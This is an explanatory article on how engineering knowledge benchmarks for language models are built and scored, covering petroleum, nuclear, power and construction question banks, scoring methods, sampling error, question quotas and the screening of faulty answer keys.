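# Testing language models on engineering knowledge: how question banks are built, and why multiple-choice and written-answer scores diverge

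## What do these benchmarks test, and how are the answers scored?

A benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give several models the same questions and compare their scores. The questions come from a question bank, which stores each question and its answer as an item, labeled by properties such as topic and difficulty. Objective items, such as multiple-choice and true/false questions, are scored against a fixed list of correct answers called the answer key. The model answers open-ended items in its own words, in anything from a phrase to several paragraphs.

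*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into tests of general ability, tests of one field, and tests of a particular property such as safety. Engineering tests belong to the second group, and now exist for petroleum, nuclear and electric power engineering.

### Why engineers want their own tests

General tests barely cover these fields. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, spans 57 subjects, but Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, found that it has little on specialised subjects and knew of no public multiple-choice test for petroleum geoscience. According to EPRI Journal, the magazine of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), public benchmarks rarely reflect the equipment constraints, protection systems, regulations and trade-offs that utilities work with.

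Standards are a good example of what a general test misses, because they depend heavily on exact numbers. Crews have to pressure-test a blowout preventer, the set of valves that closes an oil or gas well in an emergency. The current US offshore rule, in eCFR's *§ 250.737 What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, sets the low-pressure test at 250 to 350 pounds per square inch (psi). An older rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *30 C.F.R. § 250.448 What are the BOP pressure tests requirements?*, has almost the same wording but a range of 200 to 300 psi. A model could explain pressure testing well and still give the wrong range.

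Wrong answers can also do more harm in engineering than in a trivia quiz. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PetroBench* that one inaccurate conclusion from a model can lead to an engineering risk, a financial loss or an accident. Blowout preventers are among the most common topics in their drilling questions. In 2010, one failed to seal the well during the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which killed 11 people and sent oil and gas into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days (US Chemical Safety Board [CSB], 2014).

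Most of the benchmark makers are universities, industry institutes and national laboratories. Wang and colleagues, at Changzhou University and the China University of Petroleum, built a bank of 1,200 questions. Ermilov, a petrophysicist at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, produced a 505-question test alone, using a language model to draft the items. For electric power, EPRI had 94 specialists write and review questions across 35 domains. The nuclear benchmarks come from US national laboratories. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has 100 questions that experts wrote by hand. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos, has 1,239 questions.

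### One fact in four forms

The form of a question changes what a model has to do, even when the fact being tested stays the same. The table below shows this with four items about the blowout preventer. While a crew drills, it keeps the hole full of heavy drilling fluid, whose pressure holds back the gas, oil and water in the rock. If the pressure in the rock is higher, the gas, oil or water pushes into the well, which drillers call a kick. An uncontrolled kick is a blowout. The facts in the table come from OSHA's *Drilling » Well Control* and *Well Control » Blowout Preventers*, two guides by the US workplace safety agency.

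| Form | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What does a blowout preventer do? (A) Stores the pressurised fluid that powers the safety valves. (B) Circulates drilling fluid out of a closed well through chokes. (C) Closes the well so that underground fluids cannot escape. (D) Holds back underground fluids by the pressure of the liquid in the hole. | C |
| True/false | The blowout preventer is a drilling crew's first line of defence against a blowout. | False |
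| Term definition | Define "blowout preventer". | One or more valves at the wellhead that keep pressure from escaping during drilling or completion |
| Short answer | Gas starts to enter a well during drilling. Explain why, and how the crew uses the blowout preventer to deal with it. | The pressure in the rock exceeds that of the drilling fluid. The crew closes the preventer, circulates the kick out through the choke manifold and pumps in fluid of the right weight |

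In the multiple-choice item, the question text before the options is the stem and the three wrong options are distractors. The distractors are true of other things on the rig (the accumulator, the choke manifold and the drilling fluid), so a model that only links blowout preventers with valves and pressure could choose any of them. But the options also include the right answer, which a model can recognize or reach by ruling out the others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, treat answering with and without options as different tasks, because a model has to separate a right answer from wrong ones in the first and generate a right answer in the second.

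The answer to the true/false item depends on one word. OSHA counts the pressure of the drilling fluid as the first line of defence and the blowout preventer as the second, so a model could correctly describe what the equipment does and still get the item wrong. The model has no other options to compare the statement with, but it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

For the definition, the model has to say, without options to choose from, that the device is a valve or several valves, where it sits, and what it is for. The short answer needs all that plus a chain of cause and effect in the right order. However, a model that is unsure about the choke manifold can avoid mentioning it in a short answer, whereas it can't avoid option B in the multiple-choice question.

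Benchmark makers match these question forms to abilities, but the labels deserve some caution. Wang and colleagues use objective questions to test memory and the ability to tell concepts apart, and short answers to test reasoning and analysis. Yuchi and colleagues use true/false or yes/no questions for factual knowledge, numeric questions for quantitative reasoning, and "verbal" questions, with answers of a few words, for conceptual understanding. But their sample verbal question asks for the name of nuclei with equal numbers of protons and different numbers of neutrons, and a model can answer it by remembering the word "isotopes".

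The literature uses "discrimination" in two senses. Factual discrimination is a test-taker's ability to tell a true technical statement from a similar false one, such as "250 to 350 psi" from "200 to 300 psi". Item discrimination is a property of a question. The University of Washington's *Item analysis*, a guide to exam statistics, describes it as an item's ability to differentiate among students by how well they know the material, and measures it as the correlation between students' results on that item and their total on all the others. Wang and colleagues use the word in both senses, for something their models do badly and for something their question bank does well. If every model gets the 250-to-350 item wrong, the item requires fine factual discrimination but has no item discrimination, because it doesn't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

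### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest way to score answers is to match them against a key. Ermilov prompts the model to finish with a single letter, and a program then searches the reply for it. If the program finds no letter, the answer counts as wrong. Yuchi and colleagues score true/false questions in much the same way, after mapping "yes" and "true" to one label. Another method skips the written reply and takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a model never fails to answer under this method.

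Calculations need some slack for rounding and for slightly different constants. Yuchi and colleagues accept a number $\hat{a}$ when it lies within 15% of the expected answer $a$:

$$\frac{|\hat{a}-a|}{|a|} \le 0.15$$

One of their items concerns how many kilograms of natural uranium are needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The expected answer is 200, and anything from 170 to 230 counts as correct. That tolerance seems reasonable for a textbook exercise, but it would work badly for a limit in a standard. If the question were the highest pressure for the low-pressure blowout preventer test, the answer would be 350 psi, and anything from 297.5 to 402.5 psi would count as correct, including 300 psi, the upper limit in the older rule.

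A program cannot grade short written answers by comparing strings, because "the valves that shut the well" and "a device for sealing the wellhead" mean the same thing but share almost no words. Answer matching instead gives a second language model the answer and a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers wrote or approved, and asks only whether the two mean the same. Chandak and colleagues distinguish this from the usual job of an LLM judge, which has to work out for itself whether an answer is correct. The matching model's instructions can affect the score. In the prompt that Yuchi and colleagues use, the model sees the two answers but not the question, and is told that a correct answer should share at least some wording with the reference. A model that followed this literally would reject "BOP", the standard abbreviation, for "blowout preventer".

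Longer explanations usually need a rubric, a marking scheme that gives points on named criteria. Either people or an LLM can apply it. In NuclearQA, human markers place each answer on a five-step scale from correct to nonsensical. Wang and colleagues had two models mark each written answer from 0 to 10 on several criteria, averaged the two totals, and sent the answer to a human expert when the totals differed by more than one point. Eight petroleum engineers set the weight of each criterion. For short answers, the weights are 0.40 for accuracy, 0.25 for conciseness, 0.15 for logic and 0.15 for relevance. These add up to 0.95 as printed, so a flawless answer would get 9.5. For definitions, accuracy counts for only 0.25, and the rest goes to qualities such as completeness, professional depth and how up to date the answer is.

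### Why one 70% is not another

Objective questions have a floor. The score that random guessing would get is the chance level: 50% for true/false, 25% with four options, 10% with ten. Exam theory builds this floor into its formulas. In the three-parameter model that *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes, the probability of a correct answer is

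$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ its item discrimination and $c$ the guessing parameter. When an item is far too hard for someone, the fraction shrinks towards zero and $P$ falls to $c$. For multiple choice, one divided by the number of options is the natural value for $c$.

Guessing raises a total score more when there are fewer options. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly among $n$ options on the rest. Its expected score is $k + (1-k)/n$, so a score of 70% means that it knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test but only 40% on a true/false test. These figures are rough, because real models can often rule out an option or two and so rarely guess blindly. They still show that the same score on two objective tests can reflect quite different amounts of knowledge.

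Guessing earns almost nothing under tolerance scoring or answer matching, because a random number or phrase is hardly ever right. A score of 70% under these methods means that 70% of the answers were accepted. A nearly correct calculation whose final answer is rejected scores zero, the same as a nonsensical one.

A rubric score of 70% is an average of quality marks, so a model could reach it without giving a single fully correct answer. Under the PetroBench weights, a short answer with 5 out of 10 for accuracy, in the band for "noticeable inaccuracies", and full marks on everything else scores 7.5. Only a severe error, such as a breach of physical law, caps the score at 2 points. Wang and colleagues also had their own reference answers marked along with the models' answers, and these averaged 6.47 for short answers and 6.78 for definitions. A model that averages 70% on the written questions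 has therefore scored higher than the reference answers, whereas the answer key for the objective questions gets 100% by definition.

Scores also depend on how questions are weighted. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025), a set of slides on the power-sector benchmark, reports scores that count easy questions once, medium questions twice and hard questions three times. With equal numbers of each, a model that gets every easy and medium question right and 40% of the hard ones scores 70%. Without weighting, it would score 80%.

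All this makes the two results behind the debate about formats hard to interpret. In EPRI's *Four Key Insights* (2026), accuracy on electric-power questions drops by about 27 percentage points when the questions are open-ended instead of multiple choice, whereas in petroleum engineering Wang and colleagues found that models scored higher on written answers than on multiple choice. Removing the options may make questions harder, or models may be better at explaining engineering than at picking out the correct fact, but each explanation fits only one of the results.

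## How is a question bank spread over the branches of an engineering field?

The petroleum and electric-power results come from different banks, and the questions may matter as much as the formats. If one team collects textbook definitions and another asks utility engineers to write about their own equipment, a model could do well on one bank and badly on the other, whatever the format. Every score therefore depends partly on where a bank's makers get the questions and how many they give to each branch of the field.

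### Where the questions come from

University exams and textbooks are convenient sources because they already contain both questions and answers. Wang and colleagues used them for PetroBench, along with online documents and question banks for industry qualification exams. Such questions follow a syllabus, so they over-represent settled theory and standard terms. The most common topics in PetroBench's reservoir engineering questions include well testing, the flow of fluids through rock, material balance and capillary pressure, all staples of a petroleum engineering course. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PetroBench has little coverage of unconventional oil and gas, digitally managed "smart" oilfields, and carbon capture and storage.

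Licensing exams lean towards rules that every practitioner must know and questions with one right answer. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier construction benchmarks on these grounds in *AECBench*, a Chinese benchmark for architecture, engineering and construction. One of the earlier benchmarks, Civil-Bench, has 14,823 objective questions and only 269 written ones, whereas engineers often face open-ended, poorly defined problems at work. For AECBench, a team of engineers wrote most of the questions from building codes and companies' internal documents, and added licensing questions to cover the basics. Multiple choice still makes up 3,945 of the 4,800 questions (82%), and 1,602 of those belong to a single task, interpreting building-code provisions. Codes contain many separate requirements with definite answers, so questions about them are probably much easier to write than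 questions about, say, how to lay out a site.

Working experts can ask about things that no exam covers. The American Public Power Association reports that EPRI's 94 specialists wrote more than 2,100 questions from public sources, including EPRI's own reports. The bank therefore presumably favours subjects on which EPRI has published and leaves out the internal procedures that a utility's staff use every day. Models may also have trained on some of the same public documents. The bank covers 35 topics, which averages fewer than three specialists per topic and about 22 questions per specialist, so one person's preferences can shape a large part of a topic.

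Language models can write questions in far larger numbers. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) contains 57,750 items across nine engineering fields, with all questions and reference answers written by GPT-5 Mini. Naser and colleagues accept that this method can over-represent "clean" problems and under-represent the messy constraints of real projects, and they warn that items on design and codes may refer to superseded material. For example, a model trained mostly on texts that give the older rule on blowout preventer tests could write a question with the outdated pressure range as its answer. Ermilov reduced this risk by giving the model technical texts to draft from, so that people can check each question against its source.

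Some banks mix these sources. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on power grid dispatch, the work of deciding which generators run and how much they produce. GPT-4 and human experts together wrote questions and answers based on textbooks, simulations and two general benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. To test whether models notice false information, the team also had GPT-4 write fabricated or misleading content, and checked the responses against human-annotated references. GPT-4 came first among the eight models tested. It may well have been the best of them, but it had also helped write the questions, and the scores can't separate its ability from that advantage.

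### How the makers of PetroBench filled their quotas

Wang and colleagues cleaned the collected questions in five stages, partly with software and partly by hand:

1. They unified the text, removing garbled characters and standardizing unit symbols such as MPa.
2. They looked for duplicates within each format and merged or deleted them.
3. They looked for the same definition or fact in different formats, and chose which version to keep.
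4. They revised ambiguous questions and unreasonable options, and completed reference answers that had gaps.
5. They checked that each answer belonged to its question and corrected labeling errors.

The third stage matters most for comparing formats. It removes facts that appeared in more than one format, so the multiple-choice and short-answer questions tend to test different facts. PetroBench therefore doesn't have models answer the same stem both with and without options. A difference between its multiple-choice and short-answer scores could come from the format, the facts, or both. EPRI (2026) is better suited to this comparison because it rewrote a subset of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

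Each PetroBench item then received a record with ten fields, including an identifier, the reference answer, a review status and the last revision date. People assigned the format and branch, while software assigned the specific topic, the skill tested and the difficulty (basic, intermediate or advanced). People also checked samples of the skill and difficulty labels. After further screening, Wang and colleagues had 100 questions in each of the four formats for each of drilling, production and reservoir engineering. The formats differ a lot in difficulty and in the skills they test.

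| Format (300 items each) | Difficulty | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2 advanced, 298 basic or intermediate | Mostly knowing concepts and telling them apart, with some engineering analysis |
| True/false | 6 advanced, 294 basic or intermediate | Much the same as multiple choice |
| Term definition | 57 advanced, 182 intermediate, 61 basic | Mostly stating concepts, terms and basic principles |
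| Short answer | 43 advanced, 100 intermediate, 157 basic | 136 on knowledge and concepts, 81 on analysis, 64 on applying and assessing solutions, 19 on calculation |

Of the 600 written questions, 100 are advanced, compared with 8 of the 600 objective ones. The models still scored higher on the written questions, the opposite of what the difficulty labels would lead one to expect. The labels themselves may be part of the explanation. A language model assigned them based on the depth of knowledge, the complexity of the concepts and the amount of reasoning that a question requires. By those criteria, a question about the pressure range for a blowout preventer test would probably count as basic because it needs no reasoning and involves no difficult concept, even though it would be easy to get wrong.

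Few questions in any format require calculation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so PetroBench gives little information about how well models do engineering arithmetic. The quotas also don't specify the topics within each branch. Many of the drilling questions concern well control and steering the well, while many of the production questions concern pumps and other ways of lifting oil, water injection, and fracturing. A low drilling score could mean that a model is weak on well control but fine on the rest of drilling.

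### Other ways of dividing a field

EPRI divides its bank by subject, with an average of around 60 questions per topic. It also divides the questions into three levels, which it describes as early-career, experienced engineer and subject-matter expert. A score for expert questions on a single topic may therefore be based on about 20 questions.

Liang and colleagues divide AECBench by kind of work, because they think a task's mental demands affect performance more than its subject does. The 23 tasks fall into five levels: memorizing, understanding, reasoning, calculating and applying knowledge. The task of interpreting code provisions has 1,602 questions, while three of the four calculation tasks have 26, 59 and 61. The 26-question task appears to be calculation for building services such as ventilation, because eight of the nine models have scores there that are multiples of 1/26. DeepSeek-R1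 scored 96.15% on it and GPT o3-mini 92.31%, a difference of one question. The tasks in which a model writes a whole document, such as a design proposal, have 225 questions in total, less than 5% of the bank.

Naser and colleagues combine each of 55 subdomains with seven intents (definition, explanation, calculation, comparison, design, troubleshooting and code) and three levels (undergraduate, graduate and professional). This makes 1,155 combinations, and 50 questions for each gives 57,750. The released files contain 53,429, presumably because the team removed duplicates and badly formed records. Naser and colleagues define the "code" intent as guidance on codes and standards, but their marking criteria for it describe a working script with tests and clear comments. A high score on "code" could therefore mean that a model knows the regulations or that it can program.

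ElecBench divides its 1,371 questions among four scenarios: general knowledge (341), dispatch (343), monitoring of operations (354) and black start, or restarting a grid after a total blackout (333). Zhou and colleagues also sort performance into 24 sub-metrics, such as misinformation and mathematical calculation. If the questions were spread evenly over every combination of scenario and sub-metric, each combination would have about 14.

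| Makers | Bank | Questions | Main division | Questions per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | PetroBench | 1,200 | 3 branches × 4 formats | 100 |
| EPRI | Power-sector benchmark | Over 2,100 | 35 topics | About 60 on average |
| Liang and colleagues | AECBench | 4,800 | 23 tasks | 26 to 1,602 |
| Naser and colleagues | ERI | 57,750 | 55 subdomains × 7 intents × 3 levels | 50 before cleaning |
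| Zhou and colleagues | ElecBench | 1,371 | 4 scenarios, with 24 sub-metrics | 333 to 354 per scenario, about 14 per sub-metric within it |

### How far a branch score can be off

A bank holds only a sample of the questions that someone could ask about a branch. Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of all those questions correctly. If the bank's makers pick $n$ of them at random, the model's score will fall within the following distance of $p$ about 95% of the time:

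$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and a score near 50%, this margin is about 10 points, so a model that scores 50% on PetroBench's drilling multiple choice could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 1,602 questions and a score of 78%, the margin is only 2 points. With 14 questions and a score of 80%, it is about 21 points, which would put the upper end above 100%, because the formula is a poor approximation for samples that small. The Wilson interval, which is better for small samples, gives a range of roughly 52% to 92% for a model that gets 11 of 14 right.

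Saying that a model is weak in one branch means comparing two uncertain scores. For two branches with 100 questions each and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Each branch would need around 770 questions for a 5-point gap to exceed the margin.

Wang and colleagues report that every model except Kimi-K2.5 did significantly worse on PetroBench's drilling multiple-choice questions than on those in the other two branches. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking got 23 drilling questions right, against 53 in reservoir engineering and 58 in production, and that gap is far too large to be chance. But Qwen3-Max got 40 right in drilling, 46 in reservoir engineering and 44 in production, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

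Almost all the models did worst in drilling, which is some evidence that drilling is hard for them. But they all answered the same 100 drilling questions, so their agreement mainly shows that these 100 are hard. Whether that holds for drilling as a whole depends on how typical the questions are. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that general training text rarely includes details such as tool parameters and operating specifications. Even so, 100 drilling questions with fewer such details might have given a smaller gap.

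Comparisons between models in the same branch can be more precise, because both models face the same questions and a hard question counts against both. The precision depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. On drilling multiple choice, Kimi-K2.5 got 65 right and Gemini-3-Pro 56. If only Kimi-K2.5 was right on 12 questions and only Gemini-3-Pro on 3, the 9-point lead has a margin of error of about 7 points and is probably real. If those counts were 17 and 8, the margin is nearly 10 points and the lead could be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the answers to individual questions to tell them apart.

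The more branches a question bank covers, the more likely it is that one of them looks weak by chance. Slides by Tuohy (2025), in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning*, show EPRI's results for seven topics, with average accuracy from 77% in outage coordination to 90% in resource adequacy, which concerns whether a grid has enough generation to meet demand. If a model had a true accuracy of 84% on every topic and answered 60 questions on each, chance alone would typically leave about 13 points between its best and worst topics, the same gap as on the slides. Chance probably explains only part of the gap on the slides, because they show averages over several models, which won't all miss the same questions, but it is still a reason to be careful about calling outage coordination a weakness.

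The results by difficulty are more erratic. In emergency operations, the models averaged 48% on easy questions, 88% on medium ones and 82% on hard ones. If there were 20 easy questions, the margin of error for a single model would be about 22 points, and a few faulty or unusually specific questions could lower the average substantially. This is a good reason to reread the easy questions before concluding that models struggle with the basics of emergency operations.

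Asking the same questions again doesn't solve this. EPRI runs each model three times, which helps show how much its answers vary between runs, but each topic score still rests on only 60 different questions. EPRI also gives harder questions more weight, which slightly reduces precision. With 20 questions at each level and weights of 1, 2 and 3, a topic score is about as precise as an unweighted score on 51 questions.

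The formula assumes that the makers drew their questions at random from the whole branch, but in practice they took the questions they could find or write. Making the bank larger doesn't correct for this. Naser and colleagues report a 95% interval only 0.026 points wide for GPT-5's average on a five-point scale, from more than 5,000 questions. That interval applies to questions like those that GPT-5 Mini writes. If such questions are cleaner than the ones engineers face, adding more of them would narrow the interval without making the average a better estimate of how GPT-5 does on engineers' questions.

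### Equal quotas or quotas weighted by practice

PetroBench gives drilling, production and reservoir engineering equal weight, but few companies divide their work that way. On its multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scores slightly higher overall than Qwen3-Max, 44.7% against 43.3%. If 60% of the questions a company's staff put to a model concerned drilling, 30% production and 10% reservoir engineering, weighting the scores to match would give DeepSeek 36.5% and Qwen 41.8%, reversing the order. Both leads are within the margin of error, but the reweighting alone lowers DeepSeek's score by eight points.

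The company could build its own bank in these proportions, or keep equal quotas and weight the branch scores afterwards. With 300 questions and scores near 50%, the proportional bank has 180 questions on drilling, 90 on production and 30 on reservoir engineering, and the company's overall score has a margin of error of 5.7 points. With 100 questions per branch, the margin is 6.6 points after weighting. Equal quotas are therefore slightly less precise overall, but they reduce the margin for reservoir engineering alone from about 18 points to about 10.

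Equal quotas for each branch are better for a public benchmark, because its users have different mixes of work and can apply their own weights if the makers publish scores by branch. They are also better for finding where a model is weak. A bank weighted by practice makes more sense when one organization wants a single overall score, knows its own mix of work and doesn't need to compare branches.

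With equal quotas, a field's share of the questions depends on how many subdomains the makers divide it into. ERI gives every subdomain 1,050 questions before cleaning, so fire science, with six subdomains, gets a fifth more questions than aerospace engineering, with five. Wildland fire behavior gets as many as steel design. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the topics that stood out when they drew up the list and did not sample systematically from everything that matters to the profession.

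Weighting by practice has a different problem, because how often a task comes up is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Grid operators almost never have to perform a black start, so a bank that followed their daily work would contain hardly any questions about it. Almost a quarter of the questions in ElecBench are about black start, enough to measure a model's accuracy on it to within about five points.

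## How are faulty questions found, and what does the screening do to scores?

A question can be faulty because its wording is ambiguous, it repeats another question or its answer key is wrong. Benchmark makers screen for these faults before release, and other researchers often audit the questions later. Screening also changes scores. Removing a question with a wrong key raises the score of every model that gave the right answer, while removing questions that most models answer correctly lowers scores. Two banks on the same subject can therefore give different scores partly because their makers removed different questions.

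### PetroBench's quality score

After cleaning their questions, Wang and colleagues gave each one three marks between 0 and 1. The structure mark, $s_1$, depends on whether the stem contains the background and constraints that an answer needs, whether the answer field is complete and, for objective questions, whether the options are consistent. The relevance mark, $s_2$, depends on whether the question belongs to petroleum engineering and not just to energy in general. The redundancy mark, $s_3$, measures how similar the question is to others in the bank. The quality score is

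$$QS = 0.5\,s_1 + 0.25\,s_2 + 0.25\,s_3$$

and a question that scores less than 0.6 leaves the bank.

If the multiple-choice question about what a blowout preventer does got invented marks of 0.9 for structure, 0.8 for relevance and 0.3 for redundancy, its quality score would be 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.725, and it would pass.

If the bank already contains an almost identical question, so that the redundancy mark is 0.9, the quality score rises to 0.875. It seems odd that a near copy should score better, and the effect can decide whether a question passes. A question with 0.8 for structure and 0.7 for relevance fails with 0.575 if it resembles nothing else in the bank, but passes with 0.625 if its redundancy is 0.2. Wang and colleagues also flag a question when $s_3$ is above 50%, which makes sense only if a high value means a lot of overlap, so they don't seem to have meant $s_3$ to reward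 originality.

The flag limits the damage for written questions because experts review the flagged ones. Objective questions are instead checked with several models, and in the published procedure experts see them only if that check finds a problem.

The formula also accepts questions that have little to do with petroleum. A perfectly structured question gets 0.5 for structure alone, so scores of 0.1 for relevance and 0.3 for redundancy are enough to bring its total to 0.6, the minimum for staying in the bank. If $s_3$ did measure originality, the same question would pass more easily, with 0.7. A separate minimum for relevance would exclude such questions.

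None of the three marks depends on whether the answer is right. For example, a question on the low-pressure blowout preventer test would get the same structure mark whether its key gave the current pressure range or the outdated one.

### Using models to find wrong keys

To catch wrong answer keys, Wang and colleagues had several models answer each objective question that scored at least 0.6. When several models missed the same question, petroleum specialists reviewed it and decided whether to revise it, examine it further or remove it. The reasoning is that when strong and weak models all miss a question in the same way, the error is more likely to be in the question than in the models' answers.

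Wang and colleagues don't report how many models had to miss a question for specialists to review it, how many questions the specialists saw or how many they changed, so the screening's effect on scores is unknown. Correcting a wrong answer key makes scores higher and more accurate, while removing a sound question because models find it hard raises scores only by making the test easier.

Written questions had no such check, probably because a program can't count misses without an answer key, though Wang and colleagues give no reason. A low mark on a written answer could come from a poor answer, a poor reference answer or a harsh judge. Wang and colleagues could still have looked for questions on which the models agreed but contradicted the reference answer. Without a check, a weak reference answer could easily have stayed in the bank.

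The method also produces many false alarms. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them, confirming 238 wrong keys (23.8%) and finding 653 flags (65.4%) mistaken.

A more refined version uses the pattern of disagreement as well as the amount. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a ceiling $d$ to the formula from exam theory that has a guessing floor $c$:

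$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $d$ is the probability that an extremely able model gives the answer in the key. For a sound question it should be close to 1, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often than weaker ones do. Land and Bikel therefore fit the formula to each question twice, once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and treat the question as suspicious if $d=0$ fits the models' answers better.

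They applied this to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, which 114 models had answered. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys, excluding questions with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 judged the keys after reading other models' arguments for and against each one, so its verdicts aren't fully independent of the models' opinions. Precision among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. If the PetroBench team screened with about eight models, the number it later tested, a good number of the flagged questions its specialists saw were probably sound.

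Some questions that models miss are hard but correct. One geology question in Ermilov's bank asks which arrangement opens a basin between two segments of a fault whose sides slide past each other horizontally. Of 72 models, 61 got it wrong, and most of those chose the same option. A majority rule would flag this question, but its answer key is right. If the block across the fault moves to the right, the fault has to step to the right for the rock to pull apart. Land and Bikel found the same pattern in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where weaker models guessed and stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer.

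Screening can miss an error that the models share with the key. If the key has the old pressure range and the models learned the old range too, their answers match the key and nobody reviews the question. Reusing questions makes such matches more likely. Land and Bikel found errors from older benchmarks repeated in newer ones that had reused the questions. They also found that one reward model, a type of model trained to rate answers, agreed with 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Those keys may have been in its training data.

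### How often keys are wrong

Most estimates put the share of faulty questions in widely used benchmarks at a few percent. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites one estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and another that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten common machine-learning test sets. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at about 5%, although annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions, nearly 9%, as invalid in the version analyzed. Invalid questions include ambiguous ones and ones that the scoring program handles badly, so the share with wrong answer keys is lower.

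Errors in a few percent of questions matter little for a model that scores 50%, but a lot for one that scores near the top. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every answer scores about 95%, and a model that has learned the wrong keys can score higher. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the faulty questions were corrected and second from the top afterwards.

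Truong and colleagues look for faulty questions using item discrimination, which measures whether stronger models do better on a question than weaker ones. A negative value means that weaker models do better, which may indicate a flaw in the question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions they flagged with this and related statistics had evident flaws. The method needs no new model runs if the answers to individual questions are available, so the makers of engineering question banks could apply it with little computation.

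### Keeping only the questions that models miss

Some makers also discard questions that current models already answer correctly, to keep the benchmark hard. This deliberately lowers scores. It also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because models are marked wrong on almost all of these, so nearly all of them stay in the benchmark.

Suppose a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and that models miss a share $m$ of the sound questions and all the wrongly keyed ones. Among the questions that remain after selection, the share of wrong keys is

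$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)\,m}$$

If 3% of questions have wrong keys, and models miss all of those and 10% of the sound questions, then keeping only the questions that models miss leaves a set in which about 24% have wrong keys. If models miss only 2% of the sound questions, the share rises to 61%, so this selection method works worse as models improve.

Nananukul and Kejriwal audited four medical benchmarks by having twelve models answer 3,076 questions. All twelve missed 107 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer keys for those questions, and 65 were still flagged after a second review. Of these, 18 had a plainly wrong key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had another defensible answer. No clinician ruled on the flags, but easier questions were flagged far less often.

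| Questions reviewed | Number | Share with a flagged or confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all twelve models right | 60 | 0% |
| Medical, four leading models disagree | 445 | 13% |
| Medical, all twelve models wrong | 107 | 61% |
| Cybersecurity, most models disagree with the key | 998 | 24% |

Dropping the 65 flagged questions that every model missed would raise the best model's score from 88.3% to about 90.2%. The ranking wouldn't change, because those questions lower every model's score equally. A benchmark of only the 107 questions would be much worse, because most of it would measure agreement with doubtful answer keys.

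Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, includes only questions that leading models had failed. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had experts review every question, with models as a cross-check. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some questions had faults only in the worked solution, so not every unconfirmed question had a wrong answer. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original text or answer was wrong, so some of the test's difficulty clearly came from its errors.

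Judging by their descriptions, neither petroleum bank used this kind of selection. The method used to build Ermilov's bank may even have favoured questions that models can answer.

### FormationEval and its cues

Ermilov had GPT-5.2 write the questions for FormationEval. Software first converted two textbooks and some open course material from TU Delft into plain text. GPT-5.2 then wrote 5 to 12 questions from each chapter, each with four options, an answer and a rationale. A textbook on petroleum geoscience supplied 262 of the 505 questions, one on well logging (measuring the rock around a well with instruments lowered into it) supplied 219, and the course supplied 24.

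Ermilov was the only human reviewer. He checked two to five questions per chapter closely against the source and went through the whole bank in batches. He rewrote 55 questions that contained phrases such as "according to the chapter", which make no sense to someone who hasn't read it. The final audit then found one problem, a question whose source text had inconsistent units.

The rationales helped him find errors, because when GPT-5.2 couldn't explain its answer coherently, the answer was often wrong. However, screening this way also tends to remove questions about things GPT-5.2 doesn't understand. The remaining questions are ones a strong language model can both write and explain, so they are probably easier for other strong models than a human examiner's questions.

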